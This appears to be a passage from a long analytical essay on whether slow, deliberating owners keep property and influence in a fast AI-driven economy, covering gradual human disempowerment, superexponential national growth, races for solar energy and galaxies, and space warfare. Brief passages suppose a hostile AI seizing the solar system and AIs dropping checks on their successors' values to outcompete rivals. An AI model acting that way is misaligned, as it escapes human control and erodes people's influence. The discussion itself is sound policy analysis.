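Owners can lose property without anyone breaking the law. Duvenaud's example is property tax, which some people defend because it encourages older people to leave houses that are larger than they need. Suppose a family lives on $50,000 a year and owns land worth $100,000. A 1% tax costs it $1,000. If machines bid up the price of land fiftyfold, the tax takes the family's whole income and it probably has to sell. It loses its home but gets $5 million for the land. A tax that also took most of the sale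 price would come closer to confiscation.

Duvenaud expects the most dangerous period to come late, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. Officials might then consider it decadent to let a few humans use an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that space holds far more resources than the Earth, so the machines would give up almost nothing by leaving people part of the planet. Duvenaud answered that someone would have to be able to promise this on everyone's behalf. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. Clearing the forest might add only 0.1% to the city's income, but the farmer at its edge might double his own income by clearing the nearest field.

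He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting a small rent forever. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats economic concentration and the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the baseline even if AIs do what their users want, and thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. They disagree about how likely this is, and there is no comparable case from which to estimate it.

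### What happened to the aristocrats

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would probably lose out in a competitive AI economy even if they began with all the capital and everything stayed peaceful. The essay compares them to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, an example Duvenaud also uses. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed the new source of wealth.

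The relative decline of landed aristocrats during industrialisation is weak evidence that property will be unsafe. Nobody had to seize their estates for them to fall behind, because factories and railways could grow faster than rents. An aristocrat who had invested those rents across the whole economy would have kept up much better. The example is stronger evidence that owners can fall behind when their holdings earn low returns, especially if ordinary investors cannot buy the fastest-growing companies.

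One reply to the essay points out that aristocrats were never a single class with one interest. It adds that a peaceful loss of human influence is less troubling to people who think AIs could deserve to control the future, as human children do. Someone who accepts this might not mind the loss, but Slow's share would be just as small.

### Power without work

Trammell and Patel argue that democracy need not fail once workers are no longer needed. They suggest that "real power" can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI may spread that ability more widely. They compare the problem to physical fitness. People used to get fit by working, and when work became less physical, they started going to the gym. In the same way, a society could deliberately maintain a balance of power that used to be a by-product of work.

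They do not expect this to happen by default. The power to destroy is also a poor way to protect property, since using it might ruin what the owner wants to keep, and a government would have strong reasons to take that power away. More reassuringly, they also argue that if democracy lasts, redistribution should become politically easier, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work and voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

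Redistribution, though, threatens a rich owner's holdings. Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital because they think inequality will otherwise grow without limit. An extra tax of 2% a year on large fortunes would halve their owners' share in about 35 years. Slow and Fast would pay the same tax if they were equally rich and kept their money in the same place.

Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade before the investor has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. A slow owner can let its AI move the money, but a restrained owner who refuses to use tax havens pays a tax that others escape.

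Secure property doesn't help people who own none. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Anyone who spends or loses a fortune after full automation would also have no wages to rebuild it with.

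For Christiano, successful decoupling therefore includes a high quality of life for everyone as well as secure property rights. Providing that quality of life could be cheap if the economy grew enough. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before 1% of it could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take about 227 years if their wealth grew by 5% a year, about 42 years at 30%, and less than a year and a half if it doubled every month.

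Everyone could then take time to deliberate, but they would have little influence over the long run, because the gifts to all eight billion people would total 1% of what the billionaires owned. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of economic power shrinks. They also warn that the state gains power over people who depend on it for their income. If the payments stopped, those people would face absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Someone who owns shares is safer from that, as long as the courts still recognise her claim.

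### Old fortunes

Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti, in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2016), matched surnames in Florentine tax records from 1427 and 2011. They estimated that people whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. The corresponding gap in wealth was more than 10%.

It is remarkable that any difference lasted through almost six centuries of wars, epidemics and changes of government, but the difference is small. If families had kept their shares of wealth, one with three times as much as its neighbours in 1427 would still have three times as much. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from seizure and how much from spending or dividing estates among children, and it leaves out families that died out or moved away. It is therefore better evidence that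 privilege has some lasting effect than that property is secure.

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have usually come from mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of states, or plague. Japan is one of his clearest cases. The top 1% received about 20% of income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945. The real value of the largest 1% of estates fell by about 90% between 1936 and 1945, and by about 97% by 1949, after the postwar reforms. Over those thirteen years, the estates lost an average of nearly a quarter of their remaining value each year.

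A small annual risk of losing everything matters little over a short wait but a great deal over a long one. At 1% a year, an owner's expected holding shrinks about as fast as the share of an investor who earns a percentage point less each year than everyone else. If AI squeezed a century of upheaval into a decade, the yearly risk might be ten times higher, and the owner's expected holding would fall to about 35% of its original value after ten years. An owner who acted faster would face the same risk unless she found somewhere safer to put her money first.

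Some losses do depend on how quickly an owner acts. At the height of the German inflation in 1923, prices doubled in less than four days, so a saver who took a week to exchange cash for goods or foreign currency lost nearly three quarters of its value. A slow saver could prevent this by letting an AI make the exchange. Russian landowners had much less warning in November 1917, when the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land without compensation the day after taking power. Owning property in several countries would have protected them better than reacting quickly, and an owner can arrange that slowly and in advance.

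Trammell and Patel think such shocks might disappear if people use AI to lock in a more stable world. Families could also use trusts to stop their heirs from spending the capital. Fortunes could then last longer than they have in the past.

### Judgment in safety

If Slow's holding is safe, its people can deliberate for as long as they like, with no rival to punish them for reasoning badly. Wei Dai suspects that competition has kept human deliberation sound. In his exchange with Christiano about decoupling, he suggested that our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies were conquered, or adopted them to avoid conquest or to match others' living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people choose beliefs partly to show intelligence or loyalty. New technology can also disrupt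 these standards without anyone intending it, as he thinks cable news and social media have done.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about culture, that ideas which badly harmed the groups holding them tended to disappear when those groups lost out to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that culture had to keep people economically productive, and that this limit goes away once AI makes human labour obsolete. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. But a crusade played a large part in destroying them, and violent competition removes people who won't fight, whether or not their ideas are wise.

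Christiano replied that the disagreement is about degree. The hopeful view is that a few people go badly wrong and competition weeds them out, while the bleak view is that nearly everyone goes wrong and competition is the only reason anybody makes progress. He saw little evidence of the lasting decline that Wei Dai fears. He considered whether communist China changed course only because it failed to solve basic material problems, which would mean a rich and safe society could stay stuck, but he found little support for this. He added that violence and insecure property seem essential to many stories of decline, and that successful decoupling would remove both.

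Wei Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, and pointed instead to examples around him. In local policy debates, people weighed arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him, including one he had trusted with much of his money, had become certain that the American election had been stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. But competition had not corrected these people, though they lived in a competitive society. The examples show that reasoning can go badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would get worse if people were safe from competition. A defender of Wei Dai's view could answer that rich countries already protect people from most of the consequences of their beliefs.

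The value of competition depends on how much harm bad deliberation could do. Christiano put the loss from avoidable errors at 10% of the future's value. He thought competitive discipline might halve that loss but would do little about the harder errors, so giving it up would lose about 5%. If Wei Dai is right that more than half of the future's value is at stake, and competition could prevent even half of that loss, giving it up would lose more than 25%. These numbers are all rough guesses.

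A foolish owner with a secure holding would face no competitive penalty, but she would waste the whole share she kept. Christiano suggests that a careful owner could look for choices that would make her lose ground if her holding were not protected, and then think hard about whether she still endorses them. He also suggests keeping some harmless forms of competition, such as governments competing to offer the best place to live, which would punish bad ideas without a war.

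Commitments are harder to get right. Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to be held in trusts, which would protect them from a careless grandchild but could also bind a wiser one to the founder's mistakes. Restrictions on binding commitments, which Christiano leans towards, would guard against this, though he accepts that they would be paternalistic. He mentions the option of imposing them temporarily and relaxing them once people have shown a reasonably high level of competence, but this leaves open who would judge this.

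## How much long-run influence is decided in zero-sum arenas

An owner with a secure title can still lose influence while she deliberates, because other people go on competing for everything she doesn't own. Shares of influence add up to 100%, so one party's gain in share is another's loss even when everybody is getting richer. How much she loses depends on how much influence is at stake in arenas that punish delay, and even more on whether the winners of those arenas can then take the rest.

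### Losing a little and losing everything

If a slow actor loses every contest that rewards speed, but those contests decide only 10% of its influence and the winners can't affect the rest, it keeps 90%. If it instead has an even chance in a single contest whose winner takes everything, it keeps only 50% on average, despite being far more likely to win.

Let c be the fraction of Slow's influence at stake in arenas that punish delay, q the chance that Slow loses there, and s the spillover, here the fraction of Slow's other influence that the winner can then take. On average, Slow keeps

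1 − q × (c + s × (1 − c))

The table shows the result when Slow has an even chance of losing.

| Influence at stake (c) | No spillover | 10% spillover | 50% spillover | Total spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 94.6% | 74.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

Without spillover, the loss depends on the size of the arena. With total spillover, the arena's size no longer matters, so losing a contest over one irresistible weapon can reduce an actor's influence as much as losing a contest over the whole economy. A lost advertising campaign belongs near the left of the table, where spillover is low, and a lost war may belong at the far right.

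An average of 50% can also mean that Slow has an even chance of ending up with everything or nothing. If both sides would prefer half for certain, they have a reason to settle before the contest starts.

Repeated contests are more dangerous. If Slow faces one contest with total spillover every decade, with a 2% chance of losing each time, its chance of still holding anything falls below half after about 350 years. Robin Hanson generalises this in *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias. Somebody who cares only about the next 24 hours can go without work or even food, but somebody who cares about the next decade can't. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but is much less likely to survive for decades. Hanson complains that people who claim to take a long view mostly debate what they want and assume that somebody will bring competition under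 control.

A commenter on the essay argued that if competition is intense enough, the world ends up in much the same state whatever anyone does now, so people who want to make a difference should focus on futures where competition is weaker. That may be good advice about where to spend effort, but it doesn't make those futures more likely.

### What waiting costs when nobody else is racing

Most of the matter and energy that people could ever use lies in other galaxies. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year a few more galaxies pass permanently out of reach, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part we can still reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains roughly 20 billion galaxies.

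The radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost is three times the fraction of the radius lost:

3 × 1/16.5 billion ≈ 1/5 billion

By Ord's figures, a civilisation loses the chance to reach about three galaxies for each year it waits. Waiting a million years would lose about one reachable galaxy in 5,000, and waiting 50 million years would lose 1%. Waiting a billion years would lose about a fifth of the galaxies, and waiting ten billion would lose about four fifths.

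After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to our own would remain.

Losing three galaxies a year is a tiny proportional loss, though an enormous absolute one. Ord therefore thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by even one part in five billion. Better ships could justify a much longer wait. The volume a ship can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so raising the top speed from 10% to 11% of the speed of light would bring a third more galaxies within reach. Spending a million years on that improvement would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies.

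Christiano estimates that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's total value, so a thousand years of deliberation would lose a millionth. He guessed that avoidable errors in deliberation might lose 10% of that value. If the thousand years prevented even one ten-thousandth of those errors, they would save ten times as much value as they lost.

These figures depend on the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that the limits would need a new analysis if the expansion of space stopped accelerating. A more serious problem for Slow is that the figures give the loss to a civilisation if all of it waits, not the loss to one party that waits while another launches.

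### If somebody else leaves first

Lukas Finnveden raised the concern, in the discussion of Christiano's decoupling proposal, that unrestrained competition would probably lead parties to settle space as fast as possible, since each would want to claim places before its rivals. Some ships would end up too far apart ever to communicate again, so their passengers could no longer deliberate together.

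Christiano replied that there would be an enormous amount of thinking time before anyone left the solar system. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person fits a thousand years of thought into one year, while ships take years to reach even the nearest stars. Finnveden accepted this for deliberation at computer speed, but pointed out that people would still think at their usual pace, and that a civilisation with mature technology would know how to build its fastest ship and have no obvious reason to spend millennia launching it. A race to launch could therefore begin before biological humans had finished deliberating. Christiano agreed that their deliberation would have to happen late.

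A head start matters much less if ships are still improving. Suppose Fast launches a ship at half the speed of light, while Slow spends ten years designing one that is 1% faster. Fast's ship is five light years ahead when Slow's leaves, but Slow's overtakes it about a thousand years later. Slow's ship reaches Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, almost 50,000 years before Fast's. But Fast's ship reaches the nearest star before Slow's has left.

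If both ships are already as fast as physics allows, Slow can't overtake Fast by waiting. Finnveden suggested that Slow might still arrive first, because arrival times on such long journeys may vary a great deal. If each ship's arrival time typically varies by a thousand years, a 30-year head start gives Fast only a 51% chance of arriving first. If it varies by one year, Fast is practically certain to win.

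Christiano expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space. His best single guess was that people's AIs would quickly make agreements to protect them from a huge competitive loss, and that many people would then reach their conclusions over years or decades. He acknowledged that the decade or more he had imagined for deliberation might be unrealistic, and thought his guess was much more likely to be wrong than right.

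Such an agreement could give a party with 30% of the world's resources a right to 30% of the reachable galaxies, whenever it chose to use them. Christiano doubted that anyone could understand the situation well enough to divide the universe directly, so the parties might instead agree on a procedure for deciding later. Either way, they would need to check compliance before the first launch, because no party could call back a rival's ship or catch it with a ship that was no faster.

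Some parties may not want to launch at all. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that friendly AIs may answer to police forces, companies or governments whose leaders oppose settling space or have no mandate for it. A hostile AI without such limits could then have the rest of the solar system to itself, and waiting longer would not help the restrained party.

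### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The race on Earth may already have decided who gets to launch into space first. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores one way this could happen, in which the leading country becomes dominant by growing faster than all the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output and so more workers again. Davidson argues that growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up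 growth significantly. His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then and k is a constant. Differentiating it shows that output grows at a rate of k × Y, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose country A starts with 60 units of output and country B with 40, and k is 0.001. At first, A grows by 6% a year and B by 4%.

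| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The equation gives A infinite output less than a month later. That is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until some physical limit slows it.

A single delay also does much more harm under this kind of growth. If Slow and Fast each start with 50 units, but Slow begins growing a year later, Slow's share is 49% after the first year. With exponential growth, it would stay at 49%. Under this equation, with k still at 0.001, it falls to a third after 19 years and to an eighth ten months later.

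The result changes once countries trade, because the size of the whole trading bloc then determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it grew alone while the rest of the world traded together, the rest would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow the others.

Davidson thinks that threshold is within reach. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of US output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the share to 73%.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

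Cutting off trade would hurt every country, because none makes everything it needs. Chip factories, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a sudden break leaves every country with a third of its former output. The leader still has more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its output then doubles every year, it returns to its former level in about 19 months. The leader might get a favourable trade deal just by threatening a break, or it could avoid the slump by reducing its trade gradually.

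The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Other countries can buy and take apart what the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades while adopting existing technology. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with computing power. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there.

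One critic answered that people copy technology at human speed. If an economy runs a hundred times faster than before, it makes two centuries of progress at the old rate in the two years a foreign firm takes to copy one of its products. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, so copying would speed up along with invention. Either could be right, depending on how good an AI followers can buy. Followers would struggle to copy a leader that keeps its best AI for itself, but not competing American companies that sell theirs to everyone.

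Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc is most likely to make that effort, by extending existing export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also do so. Members of the winning bloc might worry that a majority of them would later do the same to the rest, as Hanson's robbers might. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

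Belonging to the larger bloc may matter more to a slow country than speeding up, because members benefit from the growth of all their trading partners. An investor who holds shares across the bloc benefits too. Even a fast country could fall far behind if it is outside the bloc.

Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on advanced AI for nine months and started with $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would finish with $512 trillion. If copying took a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would finish with about $1.7 trillion.

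### Energy that nobody owns yet

Davidson's other argument concerns unclaimed resources, above all the Sun. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected the rest could have a billion times as much energy as one that stayed on Earth, unless it ran out of raw materials first.

Suppose the leading country produces 60% of the world's output when countries become able to collect the available sunlight. Its share stays the same if it collects 60% of that sunlight, but it becomes dominant if a small lead lets it collect over 90%. Davidson does not try to settle which is more likely. Other countries could foresee the danger and resist, though the leader might win their acceptance by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

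Even dividing the Sun's energy in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Eventually it runs out of things to invent, and the others catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the Sun's energy by then, the others still have only a tenth.

How much an actor loses by starting late depends on how fast solar collectors can multiply. Suppose two actors, Fast and Slow, each begin with one collector and use its energy to build more, but Slow starts a year later. Both keep expanding until they have used up all the available space.

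| Time for the number of collectors to double | Slow's final share |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 47% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 3 months | 6% |
| 1 month | 0.02% |

In a 2013 plan for surrounding the Sun with collectors, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg assumed that each collector would take five years to build. Advanced robots might build one in weeks. A slow actor can't make up its loss later unless another actor gives up a place around the Sun, so this race has a fixed prize and an irreversible result.

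A slow actor could avoid the whole penalty by letting its AI build solar collectors while its people deliberate, because it can collect energy before deciding how to use it. An actor that requires human approval for each stage, or refuses to build in space, would lose most of its share if collectors multiplied quickly. One writer on space policy guesses that competition on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and competition for the Sun's energy nearly all of the other 30%, because whoever controls the Sun can stop others from leaving for the stars.

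### Values that gain from expansion

A delegate protects Slow only if Slow's values allow it to do whatever its rivals do. Almost nobody's values would let a delegate copy Carlsmith's locusts, which would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. At half the speed of light, going 1% faster shortens the journey to Andromeda by almost 50,000 years. If whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy, a tiny difference in speed would decide almost every contest, so r in Tullock's formula would be very large.

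Carlsmith points out that locusts also like building weapons, so they would refuse any agreement to limit arsenals. A rival that can't defend itself without using a lot of resources then has to keep putting resources into arms as well.

No such competitor exists, and Carlsmith admits that choosing the worst one from all possible value systems favours his argument. A real contest would include only value systems that somebody had created. But competition may push ordinary values closer to that competitor's. A company that starts to value growth for its own sake has a small advantage over one that values growth only for what it can buy, and so does a government that values power in the same way.

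Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Some parties have fragile biological humans to protect, and some worry about strategies that would cause suffering. A party that never considers the suffering can act immediately, even if it would be horrified on reflection.

Values and competition might also stay connected because passing values on takes effort. A critic of the decoupling idea, writing in 2022, gave this at least a 30% chance. Any AI that competes for centuries will have to redesign itself or build successors many times. One that insists on successors with exactly its own values has to check every new design, while one that is content for any descendant to flourish can skip the checks and try bolder designs. If the checks use up 2% of an AI's resources in each generation, after 50 generations it has 36% of what it would have had without them. An AI that makes these checks can't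 copy its rival's strategy, since the rival's advantage comes from not caring what its successors want.

Software may make the checks easy, because an AI, unlike a human parent, can copy itself exactly. But an exact copy is no better than the original, and a new design may act differently even with the same written goal. The critic also noted that the most powerful human societies are not the ones that police their members' loyalty most strictly, so too much concern for stability might be a handicap. If this is right, an AI that has to carry human values unchanged through centuries of competition will gradually fall behind, even if it was perfectly aligned at the start. The critic took some consolation from the argument, since it also implies that a single fanatical AI is less likely to run the future.

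### Attack and defence in space

If attackers could easily take settled galaxies, reaching them first would not make a party safe. A commenter under Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that space favours defenders in most respects, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. In the formula at the start of this section, that corresponds to a 20% chance of losing to a winner who takes everything.

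Distance is the main reason to expect defenders to win. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invasion ship must carry the fuel to stop when it arrives, which makes it much more expensive to launch. If stopping one tonne of cargo takes nine tonnes of fuel, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives. At twice the speed, by the standard rocket equation, it has to launch a hundred. The defender can build what it needs on the spot.

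A projectile that crashes into its target doesn't need to stop, and a laser beam gives no warning because it travels as fast as the light that would reveal it. But a beam can't change direction after it leaves. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an attacker in Andromeda firing at our galaxy. The attacker sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that keeps changing course could by then be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

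This protection is weaker at shorter distances. Suppose a craft keeps accelerating at a millionth of the Earth's gravity, in a direction the attacker can't predict. If the attacker is ten light years away, then by the time the beam arrives the craft can be off its expected position by up to 13 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the attacker is 20 light minutes away, about as far as Mars is at its most distant, the craft can be off by only about 28 metres. An 80% chance that galaxies are easy to defend is therefore weak evidence about whether Slow could defend its solar collectors against a neighbour's lasers.

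The commenter also raised an objection to his own estimate. The most efficient structures may be too large to dodge attacks, so a party that wanted to be safe would have to build less efficient ones. Some weapons might also destroy everything, wherever it is. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space, would spread at nearly the speed of light and wipe out whatever it reached. He cited well-informed people who thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that somebody could trigger it deliberately. If so, distance would be little protection, and a party with very few resources could threaten everyone else's.

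Strong defence protects whichever party reaches a galaxy first, so it can hurt Slow as well as help it. If conquest is impossible, the first claim to each place is final, and a party that plans to arrive later gets nothing unless an agreement has reserved a share for it. Slow does best when defence is easy and the parties have divided the unclaimed territory beforehand. If attack is easy, an agreed division won't protect Slow unless somebody can enforce it.

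### The facts in dispute

All sides accept that the galaxies recede slowly, and they disagree mostly about how long people need to think and sign agreements compared with how long a rival's economy takes to double. If the machine economy doubles every five years, a treaty that takes a year to negotiate and ratify comes into force while the parties are about as strong as when they started. If it doubles every month, it will have doubled twelve times by then, and the stronger party may no longer want to sign. AIs could negotiate faster, but only if their principals let them make binding promises.

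How quickly followers can copy the leader also matters. The best open-weight AI models are currently some months behind the leading ones, which makes little difference to their users at today's rate of progress. At a hundred times that rate, a three-month gap would equal 25 years of progress at today's rate. Economists and governments can track the gap and doubling times over the next few years, and may have time to react if doubling times fall while the gap stays the same. Researchers can also start measuring now how much effort it takes to check an AI's successors, since companies already use each generation of models to help build the next.

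Interstellar weapons are different because nobody can test them before the first ships leave. That uncertainty might make an agreement easier, as long as no party can be sure it would win.
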